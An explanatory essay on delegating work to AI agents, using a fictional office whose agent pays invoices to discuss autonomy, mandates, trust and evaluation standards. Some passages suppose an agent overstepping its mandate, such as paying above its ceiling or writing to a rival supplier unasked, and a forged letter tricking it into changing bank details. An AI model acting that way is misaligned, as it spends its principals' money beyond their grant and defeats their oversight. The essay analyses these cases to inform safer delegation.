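# Delegating Tasks to Machines: Autonomy, Trust and Standards of Evaluation

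## Handing a task to a tool, a person or an autonomous machine

Delegation means handing a task to another party, with some power to decide how to do it, while keeping an interest in the result. Managers delegate to their staff and clients to their lawyers. For most of history, people delegated only to other people or groups, and used tools to do tasks themselves. Some software and robots can now take a goal, choose the steps and act, and anyone who wants to use them needs a reason to rely on the outcome. People have long relied on machines because engineers test them before they go into service, and on professionals because professional bodies train, examine and license them before letting them practise. It is an open question whether either practice, or some mixture, works for a machine that chooses its own course of action.

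*Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues, 2020) describes how people have gradually handed over more control to their tools. A person with a hammer controls it completely, knows why it works, and alone decides whether to follow the rules about its use. As tools became more complex, users gave up control of basic operations in exchange for efficiency. With a self-driving car, they also hand over the task of obeying traffic rules. In the last stage, the machine replaces the person. According to the paper, people certified each other long before they certified machines. From the twelfth century, guild membership certified a craftsman's skill, and machines needed certification only once they began to supplement professionals.

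### Three ways to pay a supplier

A fictional office of forty people gets about 400 invoices a month from its suppliers. Handling them is ordinary office work.

The landlord's invoice is the same every month, so the office pays it by a standing order that sends £3,000 to one account on the first of each month until further notice. The office has fixed the payee, the sum and the date in advance. The bank's system does not check the invoice, so it still sends £3,000 if the landlord overcharges, or if the lease ends early and nobody cancels the order. The office relies on the arrangement because the bank tested its payment system before offering it to customers, and because every payment is the same operation. The office can see whether a payment worked by glancing at the bank statement.

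Most invoices vary, so the office employs a clerk to handle them. The office has decided in advance that she may pay anything up to £5,000 that matches an order and a delivery note, and that larger sums go to the finance manager. It leaves her to judge whether a price 3% above the order is worth a phone call, whether two similar invoices are a duplicate or a repeat order, whom to pay first when cash is short, and whether a letter announcing a supplier's new bank details is genuine. In a large company, the work is broader. *Director, Global Accounts Payable*, a job advertisement from the AI company Anthropic, lists supplier inquiries, supplier records, month-end accounts and internal controls as well as processing and paying invoices.

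Nobody could test the clerk on every invoice she will ever see, so the office relies on her because she trained, passed a bookkeeping examination, and spent her first months with a colleague countersigning her payments. The office can also hold her to account by asking why she paid a bill, expecting a truthful answer, and warning or dismissing her if the answer is bad. She knows this, and it presumably affects how she works.

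Now the office considers a software agent, a program that runs on a large language model and can use the mailbox, the accounts and the bank's payment page. It reads invoices, decides which to pay and pays them. Products of roughly this kind are on the market. According to Kiplinger's *The Promise and Challenges of AI Agents for Businesses*, a person describes a goal and sets what the agent can and can't do, the agent sends an alert when it needs approval, and a log records each step. So the office can give the agent the clerk's instructions almost word for word. Those instructions leave the agent every decision they left to the clerk, and some that the office never thought of as decisions, such as which files to open and whether to write to a supplier in the firm's name.

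The office could try to justify relying on the agent as it does the standing order, by running it on last year's invoices. That is worth doing, but the next invoice will not be a repeat of the last one, and a forger who knows that an agent reads the post can tailor a letter to it. The office could also treat the agent like the clerk and give it the bookkeeping examination. But an examination for people tests a few skills and assumes that anyone who sits it has many others, and the office does not know how many of those the agent has. The threat of dismissal also works less well on the agent than on the clerk. The office can switch the agent off or sue the company that sold it, which may well make the company careful, but the agent itself has no job or reputation to protect.

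Fisher and colleagues note that a certifier sometimes needs to know why a system did something as well as what it did. In their example, a car may break the speed limit because it has the limit wrong, or because speeding looked like the only way to avoid a crash. Similarly, if the agent pays a supplier £1,200 twice, it may have misread an invoice number, or it may have read both invoices correctly and taken the second for a repeat order. The bank statement looks the same in both cases, but the remedy is different. The office can ask a clerk what happened, but for the agent it has only the log, which may not show the reasons for each step.

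### The terms, applied to the office

Strictly speaking, the office delegates only to the clerk and the agent. It made every decision about the standing order itself, once, and the bank's system carries out those decisions repeatedly. This is automation, in which a machine follows prescribed steps and cannot choose among courses of action. Autonomy is the range of choices that the delegator (here the office) leaves to the delegatee (the clerk or the agent) within a task. It comes in degrees, and definitions differ. Fisher and colleagues, for example, also require that the system act without human supervision.

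Delegating a task differs from taking advice. An agent that marks an invoice as probably fine leaves the payment to a person, whereas an agent that pays the invoice has acted for the office and spent its money. Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026), in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, make the same distinction and note that much of the research on trust in automation concerns machines that advise. They suggest treating delegation as a configuration of four things: who executes the task, how far person and machine collaborate on it, who leads, and who has final authority. The office could let the agent execute everything and still keep final authority over payments above £5,000.

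A mandate is the task a delegator assigns, together with the powers and limits that apply to it. The clerk's mandate is to pay the suppliers from the firm's account, up to £5,000 and only against a matching order. Breaking a mandate is different from doing the work badly. If the agent pays a correct invoice for £6,000 without asking, the supplier gets the right amount, but the agent has exceeded its powers. Much of a mandate is unwritten. Nobody needed to tell the clerk not to read the partners' private letters while looking for a missing invoice. The office can't assume that the agent has understood the unwritten part, and it will have trouble writing it all down because it has never had to.

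Reliance is acting on the expectation that something will perform. The office relies on the standing order when it stops noting the rent in its diary. Reliance requires no warm feeling, and a short-staffed office may rely on a clerk it doubts. Trust involves accepting vulnerability to another's performance, and theories differ on what more it takes. Trustworthiness is whatever in the delegatee would make trust well placed, such as competence at the work and consistent adherence to the mandate. A delegator's behaviour may not reflect the delegatee's trustworthiness. An office may rely on an embezzler for ten years, and a manager may recheck every payment an honest clerk makes.

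All of this assumes some idea of what good work is. Fisher and colleagues call software reliable to the extent that it consistently meets its requirements, which they take to include making good decisions in all situations. A good decision may follow a rule or override one. They set aside the question of what a good decision is, which is reasonable for an engineering paper, but the office can't, because it needs an evaluation standard to measure the payments against. The most exact kind is a performance standard, which is a measurable requirement with a tolerance, tested in specified conditions. For example, it might require the agent to pay at least 995 of 1,000 invoices, drawn at random from last year's post, to the right account, in the right amount and by the due date.

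Such a standard is trivial to write for the standing order. The office probably never wrote one for the clerk, because it relied on the clerk's qualification instead. Somebody has to write one for the agent, and the example above is a poor attempt. Paying a day late and sending £4,000 to a fraudster each count as one error in a thousand. The example also doesn't test how the agent handles forged letters if last year's post contained none.

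### Can it, do we know that it can, and may we let it?

People who disagree about whether to let an agent pay the bills are often answering different questions. One is whether the machine can do the task, meaning that it would correctly handle the invoices that will arrive. The answer depends on the machine and its surroundings, whether or not anyone has checked. Another is whether we have good evidence that the machine can do the task. A third is whether we may hand the task over, which depends on who bears the loss when something goes wrong, whether they agreed to bear it, and what the law and the firm's contracts allow.

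The answers to these questions can easily differ. The agent may be as good on its first morning as it will ever be, but without evidence of that, the office would be foolish to leave it alone with the bank account. Or the agent may handle 500 of last year's invoices without a mistake but be unable to spot a forged letter. The office then has real evidence, but for an easier task than the one it wants done. Even if the agent can do the job and the evidence is excellent, there may be objections that better test results would not answer. The office's agreement with its bank may require two named people to approve each transfer, or the partners may feel that the decision to leave a struggling supplier unpaid until next month belongs to somebody who could explain it to that supplier.

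An organization can also let someone do a task before it has evidence that they are reliable. The office let the clerk pay bills in her first month, when it knew little about her, because a colleague countersigned the payments and a mistake would have cost little. Giving someone a task with tight limits is often the only realistic way to find out how they work.

Whether people are willing to delegate a task is a separate question from whether they may, though surveys of willingness are often treated as evidence about permission. Wheeler and colleagues surveyed 289 US adults with some experience of AI about 45 everyday and work tasks, asking each person about nine of them. Respondents were more willing to delegate communication and travel tasks than health or professional ones. Those who trusted the agent more wanted more automation. Those who worried that their lives would become less fulfilling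 wanted less, and a more accurate agent would not address that worry.

The paper describes a preference for "bounded autonomy", in which the AI does much of the work and people stay involved or keep the final say. The written answers behind this, which came only from people open to at least some automation, put a little less emphasis on control than the phrase suggests. People asked for help or joint work in 66% of the answers and for the AI to carry out the task in 48% (an answer could count under both), but they explicitly reserved review, approval or an override in only 8.8%. Perhaps people take the override for granted. The survey measures what people want for themselves, but the suppliers in the example, who also stand to lose if payments go wrong, have no say in the office's choice.

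### Agents at work in late 2026

Until recently, most offices chose between something like the standing order and something like the clerk. That has changed quickly, at least inside the companies that build agents. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, a company report of 18 November 2026, estimates how often agents doing AI research work there succeed on their own. On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, their success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. The rate also varied greatly with the kind of work. It was 79% for monitoring training runs, the long computations that produce a model, and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

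These figures are substantial, and they mainly concern whether the machine can do the task. OpenAI sells agents and made the estimates itself, which is one reason to treat them with caution. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take a person substantial effort to correct. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026), OpenAI warned that part of the rise may come from changes in which tasks its researchers choose to delegate.

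An agent's success rate can change substantially when people give it different tasks, even if the agent itself stays the same. Suppose the office's agent gets 99% of routine invoices right and 70% of awkward ones. If half the invoices it receives in spring are awkward, its success rate is 84.5%. If by autumn the staff have learned to keep most of the awkward ones back, so that only one in ten is awkward, the rate rises to 96.1%. The rate can also fall if people hand over harder work as they gain confidence.

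Tests outside the workplace also have a selection problem. The commentator Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks favour tasks a program can mark right or wrong, and that the companies' data on real work show agents managing much shorter tasks than the popular charts project. He too relies on the companies' figures, so this is hardly independent confirmation. But his complaint about benchmarks seems right to the extent that real work, like the clerk's, has many cases with no predetermined answer.

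Output per employee has risen less in accounts departments than in engineering ones. Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions* reports that at Anthropic, invoices processed per accounts-payable employee rose 1.4 times between December 2025 and May 2026, while code commits per engineer rose 5.1 times. Neither figure measures how often the work was correct.

Supervision is already under pressure, though. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that by August interactive agents worked six hours for every hour worked by employees. They also estimate that even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce. An office that can't decide whether to rely on its agent can fall back on checking everything. This is feasible with 400 invoices a month, which take 20 hours to check at three minutes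 each. A firm with 40,000 invoices a month would need 2,000 hours, or about a dozen full-time staff. Unless it hires them, it will be relying on payments that nobody has checked.

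## Autonomy as something a delegator grants

A firm that stops checking its agent's payments gives the agent more autonomy, even though the software hasn't changed. In this sense, autonomy is something one party grants to another. The US Defense Science Board (2016), which advises the Secretary of Defense, uses the word this way in its *Summer Study on Autonomy*. The Board writes that autonomy "results from delegation of a decision to an authorized entity", which may then act within specific boundaries. Describing a machine's autonomy therefore requires saying who delegated to it, which decisions they delegated and what the boundaries are. The Board adds that no machine or person is autonomous in the strict sense of the word. A clerk who pays invoices, for example, can think for herself, but she has autonomy only over payments up to the £5,000 limit set by her office.

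Philosophers often use "autonomy" in a different sense. For Kant, it is the capacity of a rational will to bind itself by a moral law that it gives itself. An office can't grant a clerk this capacity or take it away, and it can decide what its agent may pay without settling whether a machine could have the capacity. In *The age of machine autonomy?* (2023), Thomas Christian Bächle of the Berlin internet research institute HIIG argues that disputes between people who use the word in these two senses lead nowhere, because each side starts from different premises. He recommends treating autonomy as a relation rather than an essence.

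### What the delegator hands over

Cristiano Castelfranchi and Rino Falcone, who study cognition and software agents in Rome, proposed basing autonomy on kinds and levels of delegation in *Towards a theory of delegation for agent-based systems* (1998). Under their broad definition in *Levels of Delegation and Levels of Help for Agents with Adjustable Autonomy* (1999), A delegates to B when A needs or wants an action of B's and includes it in A's own plan. They treat a task as an action paired with the result it should produce. Someone who delegates a result also delegates at least one action that produces it, but may not know which action.

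Delegation varies in strength. In weak delegation, A counts on something that B will do anyway. Suppose a supplier always emails a reminder a week before payment is due, so the office stops keeping its own list of that supplier's due dates. The supplier hasn't agreed to send the reminders and may not know that anyone depends on them. In mild delegation, A brings about the behaviour without asking for it, as when the finance manager leaves a pile of unmatched delivery notes on the clerk's desk, knowing that she can't stand a mess. Strong delegation, which the 1999 paper calls strict, rests on an agreement. The manager asks the clerk to handle the year-end payments, she accepts, and each knows that the other knows about the agreement.

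People would hardly call the first case delegation in ordinary English. Even strong delegation is less than what organizations usually mean by the word. Castelfranchi explains in *Grounding Organizations in the Minds of the Agents* that an organization that delegates also empowers the other party, and passes on resources and some duty that used to be its own. The clerk, for example, got a bank login and the job of keeping suppliers paid.

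A delegation of any strength can be closed or open. A closed one specifies the task completely, as the standing order does. An open one names a result ("see that the suppliers get paid") and leaves the delegatee to find the steps. It can also leave the delegatee to decide whether to act at all, as in "if a price looks wrong, ring the supplier" when nobody has defined what counts as wrong. Delegators leave tasks open partly to save themselves trouble and partly because they can't specify everything in advance. Falcone and Castelfranchi point out that the delegator often doesn't know facts that will matter. The office, for example, can't write steps for a letter that hasn't arrived.

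The delegator can then check the result, have a third party check it, leave the checking to the delegatee, or drop it altogether. On this theory, the delegatee gains autonomy as its task becomes more open, as it receives more decisions to make, and as the delegator gives up checking. This is why the firm at the start of this section granted autonomy just by ceasing to check. Falcone and Castelfranchi (2001), in *The human in the loop of a delegated agent*, also count the delegatee's freedom to reopen the terms. A clerk who may come back and argue for a £7,000 ceiling has more autonomy than one who may not, even while both pay the same bills.

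### What the machine has to bring

The rival view locates autonomy in the machine. Fisher and colleagues call a system autonomous if it can make its own decisions and act on them without human supervision or control. By this definition, a robot that someone steers by remote control is not autonomous, while a robot with a built-in unit that decides its moves is at least partly autonomous. The definition appeals to engineers, who can examine a robot but can't do much with its owner's instructions. Even before it has an owner or instructions, a capable robot surely differs from a simple tool such as a hammer.

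In two reports, the Defense Science Board needed both delegation and capability to explain autonomy. Right after tying autonomy to delegation, the later report requires that an autonomous system be able to compose and select among courses of action, using what it knows of the world, itself and the situation. Four years earlier, *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012) had defined autonomy as a capability, but within a paragraph or so it warned against viewing autonomy as an intrinsic property of a vehicle in isolation.

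I would put this down to the word "can", which may mean "is able to" or "has leave to".

Fisher and colleagues move between the two. They describe a robot whose makers might allow it some autonomy in planning its path while a remote controller sets the destination. They leave remote surgical robots out of their case studies because people permit them too little autonomy. Inspecting a surgical robot would not show how much autonomy its hospital permits.

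In *Delegation as a communicative act*, Longin and Nguyen build a logic that separates permission from capability. An agent has permission to do something when it has no obligation to refrain, and is capable of it when its doing so has at least one possible outcome. No axiom lets one derive either from the other. Their conditions for delegating require only that the delegator think it possible that the other agent will act. A delegator who is wrong about what a machine can do can therefore still delegate to it, but the result will be good only if the machine is actually capable.

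The relational view describes the choices the office has left to the agent, and the capacity view describes the choices the agent is able to make. The two conflict only if each is taken as a complete account of autonomy. The office may leave the agent a decision it can't make, such as whether a letter is forged. The agent may also be able to do things it isn't permitted to do. Both mismatches cause trouble, and they are hard to see when "autonomy" refers to both sets of choices.

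Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, uses the word in nearly the opposite way. He calls an agent autonomous only when nobody holds a mandate over it, so he would call the office's agent "delegated" however much the office left to it. The disagreement is mostly verbal, but it can mislead, because "this agent is not autonomous" means for Ferreira that it answers to somebody, and for Fisher and colleagues that somebody has to supervise it.

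### One program, three mandates

Suppose the office buys one agent and considers three mandates for it. The model and code are the same under all three, and the agent misjudges one invoice in a hundred, or about four a month.

| Mandate | Choices left to the agent | Who checks |
|---|---|---|
| Match and propose | Whether an invoice fits its order and delivery note | The finance manager, before every payment |
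| Pay below a ceiling | The same, and whether to pay, up to £5,000 | The finance manager, before larger payments; otherwise a sample afterwards |
| Manage supplier relations | Whom to pay late, which prices to dispute, what terms to offer, whether to drop a supplier | The partners, at a quarterly review |

Under the first mandate, four bad proposals a month reach the finance manager. If she catches three, one bad payment goes out. Under the second, if 380 of the 400 invoices fall below the ceiling, about 3.8 bad payments go out each month, nearly four times as many, even though the machine's error rate is the same. The ceiling also protects the office less than it seems to, because it limits each payment but not the total. A forger who persuades the agent to change one supplier's bank details would receive every payment to that supplier that falls below the ceiling. Ten invoices of £4,900,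 for example, would give the forger £49,000.

The 1% figure is not much use under the third mandate, because most of the decisions are no longer about whether an invoice is right. If the agent makes a printer wait six weeks for payment and the printer then raises its prices, the partners may never learn whether paying on time would have prevented the increase. Falcone and Castelfranchi distinguish executive autonomy, where the delegatee only carries out a given plan, from planning autonomy, where it chooses the plan, and goal autonomy, where it may also find goals. The first mandate is close to executive autonomy. The third gives planning autonomy and moves towards goal autonomy, since an agent asked to look after supplier relations may well decide that the office should have fewer suppliers.

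The office also needs different evidence. A trial on last year's invoices tests matching fairly well, but it reveals little about how the agent would deal with suppliers, because the files record only how suppliers reacted to what the clerk did.

In practice the office would change the agent's access as well as its instructions. The agent needs a bank login for the second mandate and outgoing email for the third. If it had both from the start, only its instructions would distinguish the three mandates. *Overlaying Governance* (2026), a proposal for access-control software that takes its idea of delegation from contract law, concludes that restricting an agent's access to resources is easier than restricting everything it might do. Under its scheme, access can depend on stated conditions, expire, or require approval from several people. The office could issue a login that expires on 31 December,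 refuses transfers above £5,000 and requires two partners to approve a new payee. This would enforce most of the second mandate but very little of the third, because restrictions on a login can't detect whether the agent is treating a supplier fairly.

### Why a single scale misleads

Fisher and colleagues distinguish the level of a machine's autonomy from its scope, so ranking the three mandates as low, medium and high autonomy would describe only their level. For levels, Fisher and colleagues use a ladder from no autonomy to full autonomy, adapted from the grades that the engineering body SAE International defines for road vehicles. A vacuum cleaner that crosses a room alone has less scope than one that also schedules its cleaning around the household. Widening the scope may lower the level, because the machine takes on tasks that it can't do unaided.

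The Defense Science Board's 2012 task force reviewed many military studies of such levels and recommended abandoning them. A system often performs several functions at once, some under close human control and others under almost none, so it can sit at several levels simultaneously. The allocation also shifts between phases of a mission. Ranking systems by level also focuses attention on the computer, although the result depends on how the computer and operator work together. The task force reported that designers had added autonomous functions without considering the effect on the whole system, and that the consequences included a need for more staff and training. The office's agent, under its second mandate, also operates at several levels at once. Within one minute it may pay a £300 bill alone, refer a £6,000 bill to the finance manager and read a letter without anyone ever knowing.

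Bradshaw, Hoffman, Johnson and Woods object to single scales for a further reason in *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* (2013), which the Board cites for its remark that nothing is strictly autonomous. As Bächle quotes them in the HIIG essay, "autonomous" covers both self-sufficiency, an entity's ability to take care of itself, and self-directedness, its freedom from outside control. A system can have much of one and little of the other. An agent that reads every invoice without help but may not pay any is self-sufficient and barely self-directed. An agent that may pay anything but gets stuck on handwritten delivery notes is self-directed and barely self-sufficient. Neither is clearly more autonomous, though the second is more worrying. Since nothing is completely self-sufficient or free from outside control, Bradshaw et al. conclude that "autonomous system" is strictly a misnomer.

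Levels are still useful when a buyer or a regulator needs a short label. A level given to one function in stated conditions, such as parking in a marked bay, can be quite informative. The criticism applies to giving a level to a whole machine.

*Intelligent AI Delegation*, by Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero of Google DeepMind (2026), characterizes a delegation by who hands over the task and who receives it, by the task itself, and by granularity, autonomy, monitoring and reciprocity (whether the parties also delegate to each other). It lists eleven characteristics of the task alone, including its complexity, how much harm failure would do, and how far success is a matter of taste. It separates granularity, the size of the objective, from autonomy, the freedom to decide how to pursue it. For example, "Close the month's accounts by following this forty-step checklist" is a large objective with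 little autonomy, while "Decide however you like whether this invoice is a duplicate" is a small objective with a lot of autonomy.

The office can't tell from a list this long how to weigh one item against another. Verifiability and reversibility seem to matter most, because they determine what the office can do about a mistake. Verifiability is how hard and costly it is to check the outcome. Reversibility is how far anyone can undo the effects. Tomašev and colleagues contrast drafting an email, which is reversible, with sending one, which is not.

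How much autonomy an office can grant an agent depends on how easily the office can check a decision and how easily it can undo it. If it can do both, as with filing an expense under the right heading, it can let the agent act and review a sample later. A change of bank details is easy to check with a phone call but hard to undo once money has been sent, so the check has to come first. A new rule for sorting the mailbox is easy to undo, but the office may not notice what it has been missing, which is a reason to try the rule for a month before adopting it. Dropping a long-standing supplier is hard to judge and hard to reverse, so checking does little, and the office must either have good grounds to trust the agent's judgement or make the decision itself.

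The office can change both how reversible a payment is and how easy it is to check. A 24-hour hold on payments to new accounts makes those payments reversible for a day. Requiring the agent to attach the order and delivery note to each payment makes it easier to check. Changes like these may let the office grant more autonomy at the same risk, even if the agent itself hasn't improved.

### Delegating to something that cannot accept

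Someone may object that the office doesn't delegate anything to its agent. The clerk agreed to do the job and could have refused it, but a program can do neither, so the office is using an elaborate tool and describing it in words meant for people. Computer scientists do talk this way all the time, and Norman and Reed (2009) give a software agent that buys goods for its user as an ordinary example of delegation. But pointing to this usage doesn't do much to answer the objection.

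Longin and Nguyen do not make acceptance a condition of delegation, although part of their account seems to support the objector. They hold that relying on someone is not enough to delegate to them. The delegator must also communicate the reliance and grant a permission that the other party lacked. They allow for refusal in some cases, as when a car owner asks a mechanic for a repair, but not in others, as when a company president sends an employee to a press meeting. Their conditions concern what the delegator intends, believes and has authority to permit or require, and what the other party was free or obliged to do beforehand. Falcone and Castelfranchi go further and allow that delegation, in its basic form, may exist only in the delegator's mind and may be directed at something without a mind.

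The objection does succeed against strong delegation, which requires the delegatee to commit itself to the delegator. An agent built on a language model can produce the sentence "I'll take care of it", but the office would be rash to treat this as a promise. Despite the objection, the office can still leave choices to the agent. The bank will carry out the resulting payments as the firm's own under rules between the office and the bank, which the agent doesn't have to accept.

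The loss matters because a delegator learns something when a person accepts a task. A clerk who knows nothing about foreign tax can say so before she takes the job. Tomašev and colleagues borrow the term "zone of indifference" for the instructions that a delegatee carries out without scrutiny, and observe that current AI systems comply with whatever their safety training and system instructions don't rule out. They want engineers to build agents that stop and ask about a request when its context makes it ambiguous. An agent that did this reliably would give the office some of the benefit of a clerk's power to refuse, though it would not have promised to do the task.

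### Doing what nobody granted

The other objection is that machines sometimes exceed their mandates. A machine that does so is choosing its own course of action, and nobody gave it that choice. If it is autonomous at that moment, autonomy can't be something a delegator grants.

This need not involve hostility. Falcone and Castelfranchi classify the ways in which a delegatee may help more than the delegator asked. Suppose the office tells its agent to pay Harlow, a fictional stationer, £900. The agent might pay that invoice and also the next one, which they call overhelp. It might pay by a different route because the usual one is slow, which they call critical help. Or it might decide that the office would do better with a cheaper stationer, and write to one instead of paying Harlow, which they call hyper-critical help. They note that abler delegatees are generally less likely to do exactly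 what the delegator expected. Often nobody minds, because both sides understand that the delegator won't oppose the initiative or be surprised by it. The office has had years to build that understanding with its clerk, but only about a month with its agent.

The objection is right that a grant doesn't physically limit what a machine does, so an office that wants to predict the damage has to look at the agent's abilities and access. But the letter to the rival stationer was a fault because it lay outside the grant (G), even though it was within the agent's capacity (C). If autonomy were only a capacity, the agent would merely have exercised more of it, and the office could complain about the result but not that the agent had overstepped its mandate.

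The relational view doesn't cover cases where no delegator is left. If the office goes bankrupt, for example, its agent may keep paying bills from an account nobody has closed. Ferreira's vocabulary works better here because it separates the mandate from ownership, which includes the power to shut the agent down. Different parties may hold the two, as when a vendor runs an agent for a customer. Revoking a mandate ends the agent's authority but doesn't stop the program, so somebody identifiable needs to be able to switch it off.

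However, many actions that seem to exceed an agent's authority fall within what the delegator carelessly granted. An office that hands over its whole mailbox with the instruction "sort out the suppliers" has weak grounds for complaint if the agent writes to one of them. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026), a position paper on instructing agents, recommends giving the reason along with the order so that the agent knows what would reverse it. For example, an agent told only "Don't pay Harlow this month" can't tell whether the reason is damaged paper, in which case the order should lapse when Harlow sends replacements, or a cash shortage, in which case it should lapse when a client pays.

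Giving the agent reasons carries a risk, though, because an agent that knows the office is short of cash also has a reason to start delaying payments to other suppliers. Reasons do more to prevent misunderstanding than to prevent overzealousness. If the office can enforce a limit through the agent's login permissions, it probably should. For limits it can't enforce that way, such as dealing fairly with a supplier who is waiting for money, the office has only its instructions and whatever grounds it has for expecting the agent to follow them.

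## Trust, reliance and the decision to delegate

Many philosophers hold that people trust each other but only rely on machines, as they rely on shelves and lifts. On this view, an office that expects its agent to treat suppliers fairly, and has no way to enforce this, is only relying on the agent, even if it seems to be trusting it. The dispute is partly about a word, but it affects what the office should find out before it hands over the bank login. To rely on the agent sensibly, the office needs to know how well it performs, but before trusting a person it would usually also want to know something about their motives or commitments.

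### Who can betray you

Annette Baier's *Trust and Antitrust* (1986) set the terms of the modern debate by distinguishing trust from reliance according to how people react when someone lets them down. *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, by C. Thi Nguyen (not the Nguyen who co-wrote the logic of delegation), illustrates the distinction with a teacher whose colleague walks past the door every day at five to noon, which the teacher starts using as a signal to leave for class. If the colleague doesn't appear one day, the teacher may be disappointed but can't complain. If the colleague had promised to knock and didn't, the teacher could feel betrayed. The office depends on its supplier's unrequested reminder emails much as the teacher depends on the colleague's walk, so on Baier's view it only relies on them.

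Baier thought that trust adds an expectation of goodwill to reliance. Onora O'Neill objected that a patient may trust a doctor for her professionalism without expecting goodwill, and most later writers have replaced goodwill with something else. For Karen Jones, a trustworthy person treats the fact that someone is counting on her as a reason to act. For Katherine Hawley (2014), to trust someone is to take them to have made a commitment and to rely on them to keep it. Donati (2024), in *Trust, trustworthiness and the moral dimension in human-AI interactions narrative*, quotes Hawley's example of a precious vase. A friend who carelessly breaks the vase while looking after it owes its owner an apology. If a shelf collapses under the vase, the owner may be upset, but it would be absurd to want an apology from the shelf.

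*In AI We Trust* (Ryan, 2020) applies these accounts to AI. Ryan was responding to a proposal by a European Commission expert group that AI systems themselves should be trustworthy, as well as the people and organizations behind them. He sorts theories of trust into rational ones, where trust is a prediction, affective ones, which require goodwill, and normative ones, which concern what the other party ought to do. All three require confidence, vulnerability and a belief in the other party's competence, and a person can have all of these towards an AI system. But affective theories also require a trustee who is moved by being counted on, and normative theories require one who can be held responsible. Ryan argues that AI meets neither requirement. Only the rational theories remain, and he thinks they describe reliance rather than trust.

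Ryan uses Nancy Potter's example of a sexist employer to show why prediction isn't enough for trust. The employer treats his female staff well only because he fears legal penalties. They may correctly predict that he will keep treating them well, but if they know his reason, his stopping could disappoint them without being a betrayal.

Ryan also worries that calling AI trustworthy lets companies avoid responsibility. If the office's agent pays a forger and everyone says the agent betrayed them, they may forget to ask why the vendor sold an agent that a forged letter could fool. This is a good reason to be careful with the word, but it doesn't show that trust in a machine is impossible, since the office could say that it trusted the agent and still sue the vendor.

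Not all agent-centred theories permanently rule out trust in machines. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust*, Jones wrote in 1996 that people can rely on machinery but can trust only agents, "natural or artificial". Her criterion is whether the thing has a will. Ryan was writing about systems built for narrow tasks, and an agent that can discuss its instructions and report that it has followed them is a harder case. Still, nobody has shown that such an agent cares whether people are relying on it.

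### Trusting a rope

In a 2017 sentence that Donati quotes, Mariarosaria Taddeo describes trusting digital technologies as delegating important tasks to them and not supervising them. Trust in this sense doesn't depend on the machine having a mind. By this description, the office trusts its agent with every payment that nobody looks at, and an outsider could measure that trust by counting the payments that staff recheck. However, the description also seems to cover a short-staffed office where staff have stopped checking payments but worry about it, and most people would hesitate to call that trust.

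Nguyen's account handles the worried office better. He thinks one form of trust is an unquestioning attitude, a settled disposition to rely on something without thinking about whether it will hold. Someone crossing a muddy field full of gopher holes relies on the ground but tests each step, so they don't trust it as they would a pavement, which they can walk on while thinking about something else. New climbers may have excellent evidence that the rope will hold and still be unable to stop thinking about it, so they practise falling until being caught becomes boring. By then they have the attitude as well as the evidence, and can attend to the climb.

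Nguyen says that people feel something like betrayal when they have made an object part of their own functioning, such as a rope, a phone, a wheelchair or the steering of a car, and it fails. He compares this to how it feels when one's memory fails. He presents trust in such objects as one kind of trust, alongside the kind that people have in each other, and he doesn't claim that the objects deserve moral blame. Tallant, in *You can trust the ladder, but you shouldn’t*, also argues that people really do trust inanimate objects.

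A common reply is that anyone who claims to trust an object is really trusting its makers. *Ethics of AI in Medicine*, for example, treats talk of trusting AI as a metaphor for trusting the people who design or use it. Nguyen responds with the example of a climber deciding whether to use an old rope. The climber doesn't learn much from the manufacturer's good intentions, because the rope may no longer be sound after years of falls. An agent that has worked in one office for a year is a little like the old rope. The vendor's reputation is some evidence of how it will behave, but so are the permissions, instructions and stored notes it has acquired during that year.

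Other philosophers have tried to define trustworthiness so that machines can have it. Donati reports that, for Simion and Kelp (2023), an AI system is trustworthy to the extent that it is strongly disposed to meet the obligations that come with its function. That function depends on what the designers intended and on the reliable performance that keeps the system useful. Donati thinks this account leaves out something moral. She argues that a self-driving car swerving towards one pedestrian rather than another isn't comparable to a shelf collapsing, even though the car isn't a moral agent, and she places such systems somewhere between people and objects. Her view seems right about how much is at stake, but high stakes alone don't show that the passengers trust the car in Hawley's sense, since thousands of lives also depend on a dam, which has made no commitments.

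### What the dispute changes about the evidence

If the office can rely on its agent but not trust it, evidence of performance may be enough. The office needs to know how often the agent pays correctly in the conditions the agent will meet, and can ignore what the agent wants or has committed to do. If the office can trust the agent in Baier's or Hawley's sense, it also needs some evidence of the agent's goodwill or commitment, which a record of correct payments does not provide.

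Motives also help with prediction, so this contrast is less sharp than it looks. If Potter behaves well out of fear, his staff can expect trouble when the law changes or when he thinks he won't be caught. Similarly, the office's agent may never have paid a forger because it checks new bank details, or because no forger has written yet. Both explanations fit the agent's record, but they lead to different predictions about next month. So an office that only relies on its agent may still need evidence about how the agent works. The more next month's invoices differ from those in the trial, the more of this evidence it needs.

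Any meaningful commitment has to come from the vendor, which could promise to refund wrong payments. Such a promise doesn't directly make the next payment more likely to be right.

Nguyen's account raises the question of when it is reasonable to stop reassessing an agent's reliability, which the rest of the debate mostly overlooks. An unquestioning attitude saves attention, and an office that reconsiders its agent's reliability with every invoice gains little by delegating the payments. But the office needs to decide in advance what would make it start questioning the agent again. Sensible triggers would include a change in the underlying model or a complaint from a supplier.

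### Two working models of trust

Researchers who study trust in workplaces and control rooms have mostly asked what people base their trust on, leaving the question of betrayal to philosophers. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, whether or not one can monitor or control that party. It traces trust to three qualities people perceive in the other party. Ability is skill in the relevant domain, benevolence is wanting to do good to the person trusting them, and integrity is keeping to principles that person finds acceptable.

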